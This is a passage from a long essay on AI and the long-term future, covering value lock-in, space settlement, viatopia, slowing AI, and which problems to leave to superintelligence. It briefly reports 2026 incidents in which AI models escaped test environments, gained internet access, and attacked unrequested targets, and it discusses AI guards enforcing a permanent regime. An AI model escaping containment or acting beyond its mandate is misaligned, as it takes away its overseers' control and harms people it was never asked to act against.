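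The stored system must also survive unchanged. Software doesn't age, and error correction can protect it from damage. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption between checks, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 3 times in a million, and a vote among seven about once in 30 billion. (A fire that destroys all seven copies at once defeats the scheme, so the government would keep them on different continents.)

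The government also needs agents to enforce the rulings. Today these are soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse or join a coup. AI systems aligned with the constitution would do neither, and they could watch everyone who might disobey or rebel. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so one artificial guard per person would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. If the price of computing fell sixfold per decade, the slowest historical rate that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the yearly cost would be about $2,400 per person after 20 years.

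The goals of AI guards that learn on the job may gradually change. The government could reset the guards often, have less experienced copies supervise them, and put difficult decisions to many copies that had been given the evidence in different orders.

A regime doesn't need to have all this in place on its first day. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose each stage has a 10% chance of failure. A regime that has to renew itself every decade has a 35% chance of lasting a century and practically none of lasting a thousand years. If each stage is instead twice as long as the last, 17 stages cover more than a million years, and the regime has a 17% chance of getting through them all. If the chance of failure also halves at every stage, the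 regime has an 81% chance of never failing. The argument is stronger than it first sounds, provided that security does build on itself in this way.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and they are most confident about millions of years on Earth, where a regime could forbid all change. They assume that somebody has solved alignment, but only a fairly easy version of it, because a dominant institution could use human-level AI and ban anything more capable. The institution needn't be a tyranny, since it might have a constitution that only a democratic vote could change.

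Some people would probably want their decisions to last indefinitely. MacAskill points to the many rulers who tried to entrench their beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people and helped to wipe out their faith within 150 years. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish reason to entrench themselves. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, other people remove most dictators before they die of old age, and the loyalty of the AI guards matters much more for staying in power than immortality does.

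### Dividing up the stars

An early choice can last even if no single government wins. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever settles it first can keep it, and the first division of space may be nearly permanent, although owners might trade or give systems away. Letting settlers keep whatever they reach first would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because launching small probes to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

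Physics gives defenders some advantages. An invasion ship has to stop when it arrives, and as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, it must carry its own braking fuel and accelerate that fuel on the way. The fuel needed rises steeply with speed. If the exhaust leaves at 5% of the speed of light, a ship braking from 10% of light speed must start braking with about 7 times its final mass, and one braking from 20% with about 55 times. A laser doesn't need to brake and gives no warning. But 80,000 Hours notes in a discussion of war in space that anyone firing from the Andromeda galaxy would see their target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit a star, but would miss anything that had deliberately changed course.

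Both arguments concern wars between galaxies, whereas MacAskill's claim is about star systems. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so an attacker there would be relying on information about eight years old when the beam arrived. A large structure might not be able to move far enough in that time. The case for defence is therefore weaker between neighbouring stars, which is where any settlement would begin. A projectile that never slows down can't capture a planet, but it can wreck one, and that threat might be enough to make the owner hand over territory. Unknown physics could favour either side.

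Permanent borders alone wouldn't preserve what people do inside them. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argued that settlements that couldn't communicate in reasonable time would diverge. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that every expedition can carry the same stored values and procedure for settling disputes. Forethought discusses a version of this in which each probe carries a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce property rights. That would work only if those who launched the probes agreed on the nightwatchman before the first probe left.

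### What could still end a locked-in regime

New evidence is the hardest problem for a regime that wants never to change. People revise their goals when they learn things, and an AI system may do the same if it stores its values among its other habits of thought, as people seem to. The concepts in its goals can also become unclear. Suppose the constitution guarantees every citizen one vote, and a citizen then makes a million copies of himself. Error correction can't determine whether each copy gets a vote, because the stored text hasn't been corrupted. The regime could ask a fresh copy of the original AI system for a ruling, but if several fresh copies disagree depending on which arguments they hear first, the founders' intention doesn't settle the matter. The regime could then ban the troublesome arguments, or philosophy altogether. It might last a long time that way, but it would understand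 less and less about whether its goals make sense.

Random misbehaviour is less dangerous when the guards misbehave independently. If each of 101 guards had a 10% chance of turning against the regime for reasons of its own, a disloyal majority would be almost impossible. But because the guards are copies, an argument or a software flaw that turns one may turn all of them at once, which couldn't happen to a human army. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every source of drift, and that centralised power might be vulnerable to hacking in ways that dispersed power isn't.

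Rivals may also outgrow a regime that spends heavily on staying the same. A competitor that starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster would overtake the regime after about 4,600 years, a very short time on the scale of these arguments. This is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the regime has overwhelming economic and military dominance, which would let it stop any rival early. Without a dominant power, values would last only if they no longer affected who won the competition, perhaps because AI systems pursue wealth equally well whatever their final goals, or because no unclaimed resources remain.

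These objections make a trillion years of perfect fidelity doubtful, but they are much weaker evidence that the yearly rate of cancellation must stay where it has been. A regime that failed once in 100,000 years on average would fall far short of a trillion years, but would still far exceed Tarsney's threshold with settlement, which is 7,400 years.

### What history can show

Economists have measured some effects that lasted for centuries. In one of the best-known studies, "The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining *Mita*" (2010), Melissa Dell examined a forced labour system that Spain imposed on part of the Andes from 1573 to 1812. Communities inside a boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the boundary with those just outside. Nearly two centuries after abolition, household consumption was around 25% lower inside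 the boundary, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

In "The Standard Errors of Persistence" (2019), Morgan Kelly raised a statistical objection to many such studies. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so 200 districts may provide far fewer than 200 independent observations. Kelly took more than two dozen persistence studies from leading journals and replaced their historical variable with random noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of them, the noise commonly explained the modern outcome better than the history did. Historians add that linking an old cause directly to a modern outcome ignores everything in between. Dell's study deals with this better than most, because she traces the effect through landholding, schooling and roads. Comparing districts along a boundary also removes many of the differences between distant regions,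 though it still assumes that the two sides would otherwise have been alike.

Even if Dell's result is exactly right, it is weak evidence about the very long run. An effect with a 1 in 100 chance of being cancelled each year would have about a 15% chance of surviving the 189 years from abolition to her household data. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of survival is 83%, and at 1 in 1,000,000 it is over 99.9%. The finding is therefore some evidence that such effects don't fade quickly, but it barely helps distinguish effects that last a thousand years from those that last a million. Economists also tend to study the effects that lasted, which makes persistence look more common than it is. Nobody set out to keep the Andean villages poor, so the case shows how long an effect can last through inertia, but not how long AI enforcement would last.

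### Is this century unusually influential?

If AI is about to make lasting choices possible, people alive now have extraordinary influence. Parfit called the present the hinge of history. In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", MacAskill argued against the claim that this is the most influential time, meaning the time when resources spent directly on improving the world do the most good. If civilisation will last a million centuries and we know nothing about which matters most, the chance that it is this one is 1 in a million. Overcoming those odds would take extremely strong evidence, and people are prone to overrate their own era. He also argued that knowledge keeps improving, so a medieval longtermist who spent money on spreading Christianity would have done better to leave it to later people who knew more.

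Ord replied to an early version of MacAskill's arguments that centuries should not all be treated alike, because decisive events are more likely to come early. A civilisation can go extinct only once, and a permanent settlement leaves later generations less to decide. Under one common rule, an event that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. That chance is about 1% if we count the roughly 100 centuries since farming began, and about 1 in 3,000 if we count the some 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*. Evidence about AI could plausibly outweigh either starting estimate. In a later reply, Andreas Mogensen objected to both of MacAskill's arguments and found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous.

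Ord's reply seems right about the starting odds, but it does not refute the argument from growing knowledge, because a decisive century can arrive before anyone understands how to act in it. Someone planning research only needs some decisions in the coming decades to be important and hard to reopen, whether or not this is the most influential century.

MacAskill's more recent position is compatible with his earlier doubts. In the forum post about his essay, he gives a chance of more than 1 in 3 that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years. In the essay, he estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This implies that the best possible forecast of the future's value made in 2100 would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the true value, compared with roughly zero for a forecast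 made today. The estimate is a personal one with no model behind it. It also measures how much events will settle, which could be a great deal even if nobody steers them.

### When an early choice matters

An early choice matters in the long run only if its effects last, things could have gone otherwise, and people can tell which option is better. The first two conditions, persistence and contingency, are already familiar factors in judging an event. The third is easier to overlook, because a permanent and avoidable mistake meets the first two.

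Suppose diplomats are choosing between two rules for dividing star systems. In this invented example, there is a 10% chance that their choice will last, and a 20% chance that later diplomats would otherwise have reached a different result. The diplomats have a 60% chance of picking the better rule and a 40% chance of picking the worse one, a net advantage of 20 percentage points over choosing the other rule. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of the difference in value between the rules. Research that raised their chance of being right from 60% to 70% would double the gain, as would doubling the chance that the rule lasts. If their judgement were no better than a coin toss, making the rule more durable would have no expected benefit, and if it were worse, durability would do harm.

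## What should be aimed for before the best outcome is known?

In the diplomats' example, one rule was better and the only difficulty was finding out which one. People planning for a world with superintelligence often don't know what "better" would mean. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

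Plans need a target even before the best outcome is known, because choices such as whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and whether to let AI systems own property, depend partly on where society ought to end up. But any target people choose now will contain moral mistakes they can't see. A European designing the perfect society in 1700 would probably have given women no vote and might well have kept slaves. Later generations could undo such a design, but they might never get the chance if AI systems enforced it.

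### Three kinds of target

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill rejects utopianism, his term for working out what the ideal society is and steering towards it. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described many ideal societies that now look dreadful, and he sees no reason why today's designs should fare better.

Others would fix the most urgent problems one by one, without aiming for a particular long-term outcome. The philosopher Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks that superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once. People will have to choose, for instance, between accelerating AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security, and fixing whatever is most urgent doesn't help them choose.

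MacAskill would aim for an intermediate state from which good outcomes can still be reached, much as someone lost in the wilderness who doesn't know the way home can climb to higher ground and look for it.

The three approaches would treat the legal standing of digital minds differently. A utopian would decide now what rights such minds should have permanently. A piecemeal reformer would ban particular cruelties as people discovered them. Someone aiming for an intermediate state would also ban them, but would be wary of giving the vote to minds that can copy themselves, because the copies might soon form a majority and nobody could then reverse the decision.

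Piecemeal reform works well where people can notice a mistake and correct it, as they can in most of politics. MacAskill's objection to it is convincing mainly for decisions that people can't reverse.

### The long reflection and viatopia

Before the idea of viatopia, Ord and MacAskill promoted the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what kind of society would be best. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then reflect, and only then set out to achieve its potential.

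MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for any intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like. Another might be a society in which groups with different values trade, experiment and learn from one another, even if they never hold a general debate about what future to aim for.

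MacAskill describes what such a society needs by borrowing John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would be useful to a society whatever future its members prefer. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society steer, and he calls the whole list provisional. He gives no tests for whether a society meets the conditions, so the tests in the last column are only illustrations.

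| Condition | Long reflection | Viatopia | Possible sign that a society meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe from calamity | Very low catastrophic risk | Near misses with weapons or AI become rare |
| Stability | A stable state of the world | Nobody can easily overturn its structures | Leaders who lose power give it up |
| Open options | People debate the best society before building it | Many different futures remain possible | The society can repeal its biggest recent decisions, and sometimes does |
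| Good deliberation | Debate about the good life | People want to reflect, and better arguments win over time | Separate groups with the same evidence come to similar views |
| Resources and cooperation | Not part of the definition | Abundance, knowledge, trade and the ability to avoid war | Ordinary statistics on output, trade and conflict |

Even a society that passed every test for these conditions might not be on track for a near-best future. Agreement between separate groups could come from a prejudice they share. We know that education helps teenagers who don't know what to do with their lives, because millions of them have grown up and said so. Nobody has watched a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence, so the link between these conditions and a near-best future is a guess, though a reasonable one.

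The longer a society plans to reflect before settling its future, the lower its risk of extinction must be for reflection to be worthwhile. Suppose that settling the future today would secure 10% of the best possible value, whereas settling it after 1,000 years of reflection would secure 30%. If the risk of extinction during the reflection is 1% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, and the expected value is 27%. At 20% per century, the chance of survival is 11% and the expected value is about 3%, so settling today would be better. The break-even risk is a little over 10% per century. But if AI advisers could help people complete the same reflection in 50 years, the expected value would be 27% even at a risk of 20% per century.

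### Keeping options open and steering

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill distinguishes keeping options open from steering. Keeping options open means delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, such as a rush to claim resources in space. Steering means trying to improve whichever path civilisation takes, for example by improving how a superintelligence project governs itself. Steering requires a view about which paths are better, while keeping options open mostly requires believing that future people will judge better.

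Agreements with expiry clauses are a good example of the first kind. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later, which came into force four years after that. According to MacAskill, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

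An expiry clause keeps options open only while power stays reasonably balanced. The diplomats dividing star systems had a 60% chance of picking the better rule. If their treaty expires after 20 years, before anyone has settled much of space, their better-informed successors would have an 80% chance, provided no country can dictate the new terms. If one country has grown strong enough to do so, the chance might be only 30%. If the probability of that happening is *q*, the clause leads to the better rule with probability 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, which exceeds 60% only if *q* is below 40%.

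The drafters also have to decide what happens if nobody agrees on a replacement. If a space treaty lapses, the country with the most rockets has a reason to block a new one. Twenty years may also be far too long during an intelligence explosion, since at a century of progress per decade the treaty would span 200 years' worth of new technology. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation, though the owners of large data centres could then make it expire sooner.

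### Slowing AI down

Slowing an intelligence explosion could delay many hard-to-reverse decisions at once. Governments would have longer to think about digital minds, space and military AI, even if nobody had yet worked out a policy on any of them.

A country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. MacAskill replies that most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would be alarmed by an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose their own positions. He also thinks spies would soon discover any cheating, so each country could respond to what the other did. This makes cooperation easier than in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

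Whether this works depends on how much a country can gain by cheating before others notice. Suppose each country gets 3 units a month while both go slowly, 1 if both race, and 10 if it has won outright. A country that cheats has a month before it is discovered, which gives it a probability *p* of winning. Otherwise both race. Cheating then gives it a long-run average of 10*p* + (1 − *p*) units a month, which is more than 3 if *p* is above about 22%. In ordinary times, a month's secret lead in AI would hardly ever be decisive, but during a very fast intelligence explosion it might be. An agreement to go slowly is therefore easiest to keep before the explosion becomes fast, when governments also have less reason to want one.

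Alternatively, the leading country could build a big enough lead to slow down safely, and it might persuade its rival to accept this by promising to share the benefits. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of getting all of them. The expected share is the same, so his argument assumes that extra benefits are worth less to a country the more it already has. He acknowledges that plans with a single leader risk creating one extremely powerful entity, and he prefers versions that divide power among several companies or democracies. Without that division, the leading country could use the slowdown to take away the options it was meant to preserve for everyone else.

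### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to have the option of buying time, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Some of them had doubts, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

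*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading company, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

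Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of such work would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. It is sensible to judge any delay by whether people can use the extra time to learn something, since the time is worth little otherwise.

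OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

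On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace across the industry. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

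A waiting period mainly limits how many generations of AI can build on one another in a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. A company that trains a new model every four months would hardly be affected by a 14-day wait, while one whose AI could design a successor in a week would have to slow down a lot. But the older models can keep working during the wait, so progress wouldn't stop. Anthropic's six-week training delay is small compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gaining one year would take nearly nine such delays across the whole industry.

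AI companies have not slowed down together. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, before Amodei's second essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of that essay, adds that Anthropic has since paused further general releases, and that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump opposes new rules and could veto them.

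Critics disagree about whether Amodei's proposals go too far or not far enough. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who could stop AI projects, and thinks that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants stronger measures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that companies could game their risk reports and that evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei's objection to a pause is mostly about China or about losing the benefits of AI.

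Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei's September essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would give people more time to prepare for AI products, but it could also leave a few companies with far more capable systems than anyone else, which would make it harder to keep options open.

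### Objections to intermediate targets

Viatopia may be less neutral than it looks. A believer who thinks God has already revealed how people should live has little reason to keep other futures possible. Someone who cares most about preventing extreme suffering would want to permanently rule out some futures, starting with those in which trillions of minds are in agony. MacAskill can answer that viatopia only has to be less controversial than a utopia, and it probably is. But his list of what viatopia includes has both abundance and very low risk, without saying how much of one to give up for the other. It therefore doesn't settle the choice between faster and slower AI, which he says piecemeal reform can't settle either.

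Rivals would also have to agree on at least some of the conditions. When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on AI safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The two countries had also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, although VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent's speech of 10 November did not make clear whether the channel was working.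 Perhaps rivals can accept conditions one at a time even if they would never accept the whole list.

A more worrying possibility is that someone imposes the intermediate state by force. During a long reflection, one impatient country could end the debate for everybody by sending out probes to claim the galaxy. Any authority strong enough to prevent this would be strong enough to make itself permanent, and could justify staying in power by saying that humanity hadn't finished reflecting. MacAskill wants structures that are hard to overturn, but this is dangerous if they turn out to be a mistake. An expiry clause helps only if somebody other than the authority can enforce it, so dividing power has to come first.

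Delay also leads to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would prevent one in six of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean 10 million more deaths, or 0.125% of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only these 8 billion people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 5% should accept the delay if it removes more than a fortieth of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the low figure that Greaves and MacAskill used, the delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk.

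These costs come from slowing AI. Reflection alone need not delay any cures, since a society can use every treatment it has while postponing decisions about distant galaxies or permanent constitutions.

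## Why not leave the remaining problems to a superintelligence?

If a society can postpone its decisions about distant galaxies, researchers can perhaps postpone studying those decisions too. Deferral, which people in the field often call punting, means leaving a question until AI systems, or people with AI help, can answer it better. The strongest version defers every question except alignment.

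If a superintelligence is misaligned, it will take control, and even a good treaty on space or a good law on digital minds will no longer matter. If it is aligned, it can draft better ones in an afternoon than today's researchers could in ten years, and do the moral philosophy behind them as well. Work on these subjects is therefore wasted either way. Only work on aligning the superintelligence is worthwhile, so anyone who can help with that should work on nothing else.

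### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

Bostrom gave the classic argument for deferral in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He cites a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important and didn't. He argues that a discovery's value lies in making the result available earlier than it otherwise would have been, and for most theorems a few years make little difference. Since a superintelligence would be better than today's thinkers at fundamental questions, Bostrom suggests that philosophers set some of those questions aside and work on ensuring they have more competent successors.

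Bostrom wanted people to choose problems that need solving before the intelligence explosion, where a solution would help in many scenarios and a little extra effort would make a large difference. He thought the two best objectives were strategic analysis and building a capable group of people and donors, so he did not recommend working only on alignment. *Superintelligence 29*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists technical safety work among his further suggestions. One reader in that group rejected the idea of deferring philosophy. He argued that the hardest problems in the book concern what "value" means, so it would be better to slow down science until philosophy catches up.

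Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a forceful recent case for worrying about misalignment first in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, adds that the AI companies' goal of building AI that can do anything a human can now seems within reach. Someone who thinks misalignment is 95% likely should value preparation for an aligned world at a twentieth of what it would be worth if alignment were certain, whether or not an aligned system could help with that preparation.

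That is a good reason for such a person to leave space law alone. But a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence isn't alignment research either, and people would have to agree on it before superintelligence existed. Lawfare objects that the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question matters most for deferral, because the argument for deferring assumes that nothing decisive will happen before then.

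In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic from this camp accuses MacAskill of staking humanity's whole future on whoever builds superintelligence using it wisely. MacAskill answers that he doesn't trust them to do so. He expects people to get the future badly wrong even if alignment succeeds, and he thinks the other side is the one relying on a single plan.

### When waiting is right

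In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should defer many projects. Their example is searching for new drugs by hand, when AI may soon do it far faster. Suppose a chemist would need four years to find a compound that saves 10,000 lives a year. If, without AI, nobody else would find it for 30 years, her work brings the drug forward by 26 years and saves 260,000 lives. Her work saves only 10,000 lives if AI would find the compound in year five, and none if AI would find it in year three.

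The example covers only the search, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate drug development less than mathematics, because experiments are slow and expensive. Someone who spent the same four years making clinical trials faster would shorten the testing of every compound AI later found. So it matters whether later AI systems will replace a piece of work or depend on it.

They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technologies for shaping people's preferences until later, although they want at least a few people to develop expertise in them now. They think the argument for deferring everything else fails because superintelligence won't arrive all at once, before anything important has happened, in the hands of people ready to use it well.

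### Problems that come before the help

Some problems will arrive before any AI can solve them. AI could damage a society's ability to reason, for example by producing persuasive arguments for false claims, before any AI can competently advise on how to govern such systems. A group might also use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since AI systems could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

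People disagree somewhat about how much of this needs studying now. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, an essay by researchers at Forethought, proposes a "just-in-time" approach, in which questions about later stages wait unless there is a definite reason to study them now. The essay argues that there is relatively little case for working directly on coups that would require very strong AI, because people will have AI help with strategy by then, and smaller changes usually come before bigger ones of the same kind. But it recommends work on earlier coups and on slower concentrations of power.

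This condition means that research is needed as well as action. Legislators can't repair a constitution until someone works out which of its protections depend on officials and soldiers being able to refuse an order. If they wait to see which protections fail, the failure may leave them with no power over the people responsible for it.

People can also change the order of events, for instance by agreeing to postpone settling other stars until a superintelligence can help divide them. Reaching that agreement requires diplomacy now, but hardly any research on how to divide the stars.

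### Precedents and slow institutions

Other opportunities to influence a problem close before the problem arrives. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. They also point out that the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because for most of that time hardly anyone could have profited from breaking the agreement, and nobody knows whether a precedent would hold once breaking it was worth trillions of dollars.

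A precedent calls for research when the better option isn't obvious. If everyone already knew the right rule, campaigners would be more useful than researchers. But a rule that a human must approve every strike becomes meaningless if an officer has to approve thousands an hour. Someone needs to find a rule that would still work with much more capable weapons before the negotiations end.

Slow institutions cause a similar problem. Let *H* be the year in which AI can help with a problem, *C* the year in which the problem arrives, and *L* the number of years people need to put an answer into practice. People can safely wait for the help only if

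*H* + *L* ≤ *C*.

Suppose a superintelligence can help from 2031, the problem arrives in 2033, and solving it requires a new institution that takes three years to negotiate and set up. If that work waits for the superintelligence, the institution opens in 2034, a year too late. Waiting would work if AI advice cut the three years to one and a half. AI might speed up the drafting that much, but people would still have to read the draft, argue about it and vote on it.

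Rules also cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the American meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Human thought is also hard to speed up. If the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

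Elections and appointments are probably the most important delays. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion begins may hold it throughout. People can also lose influence they have now. Companies need machine learning researchers today, so those researchers could refuse as a group to work for any company that crosses certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of this influence to disappear once AI can do the researchers' jobs.

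These delays mostly call for action. People who want responsible leaders in office, trained officials or a system for detecting new diseases should start work on them, and more theory would add little. A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* argued that AI could speed up nearly all strategy work because it is almost entirely mental, whereas disease monitoring involves delays that more thinking can't remove. The commenter still thought strategists could help by working out which preparations take longest.

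It may also be hard to tell when to stop waiting. If every advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that anything serious has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Choosing a good trigger is a small research project, and it is useful only if someone finishes it before the trigger would have been met.

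### A bargain for rivals who don't know who will win

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China could promise now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of everything.

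This argument, like the one for the leading country's guaranteed 80%, works only if extra resources are worth less to a country the more it already has. The table compares the offers for a weaker country with a 20% chance of winning and a stronger one with an 80% chance, with the value of holding everything set to 1.

| What the country values | Weaker: certain 20% | Weaker: 20% chance of everything | Stronger: certain 80% | Stronger: 80% chance of everything |
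|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of its share | 0.447 | 0.2 | 0.894 | 0.8 |
| Its share (linear) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Having more than half | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With square-root values, a 20 to 80 split more than doubles the weaker country's expected value and raises the stronger one's by about 12%. The weaker country would accept any share above 4%, whose square root is 0.2, and the stronger would accept any share above 64%, so any deal that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36% is better for both than a race.

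Once one side has won, it has everything, and giving away a fifth would reduce the value it gets from 1 to 0.894. The opportunity for a deal shrinks before then too. If the weaker country's chance of winning falls from 20% to 2%, the most the stronger one would rationally offer falls from 36% to about 4%. In Bostrom's version of the argument, it gets harder to persuade the frontrunner to share as the race nears its end. He also sees a difficulty with negotiating early, since governments won't negotiate seriously about superintelligence until they believe it is coming.

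With linear values, neither side gains from the certainty. Utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible may have linear values, because a billion galaxies could hold a billion times as many people as one. Bostrom thinks ordinary selfish people are much easier to satisfy. He guesses that most of them would take 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000. But he expects digital minds to give people new uses for great wealth. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times as long as a millionaire, but a digital billionaire could buy a thousand times as much computing power, and perhaps that much more subjective time.

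Some rivals may care mainly about rank. In the last row of the table, the weaker country cares only about coming out ahead, so it turns down the guaranteed 20%.

Countries with linear values may still have a reason to agree if racing could ruin both sides. With a 10% risk of ruin, the weaker side can expect 0.18 from the race and the stronger side 0.72, which leaves 0.1 for them to share if they cooperate. Overconfidence can prevent agreement. If each side has square-root values and believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56% of the total, so both demands can't be met.

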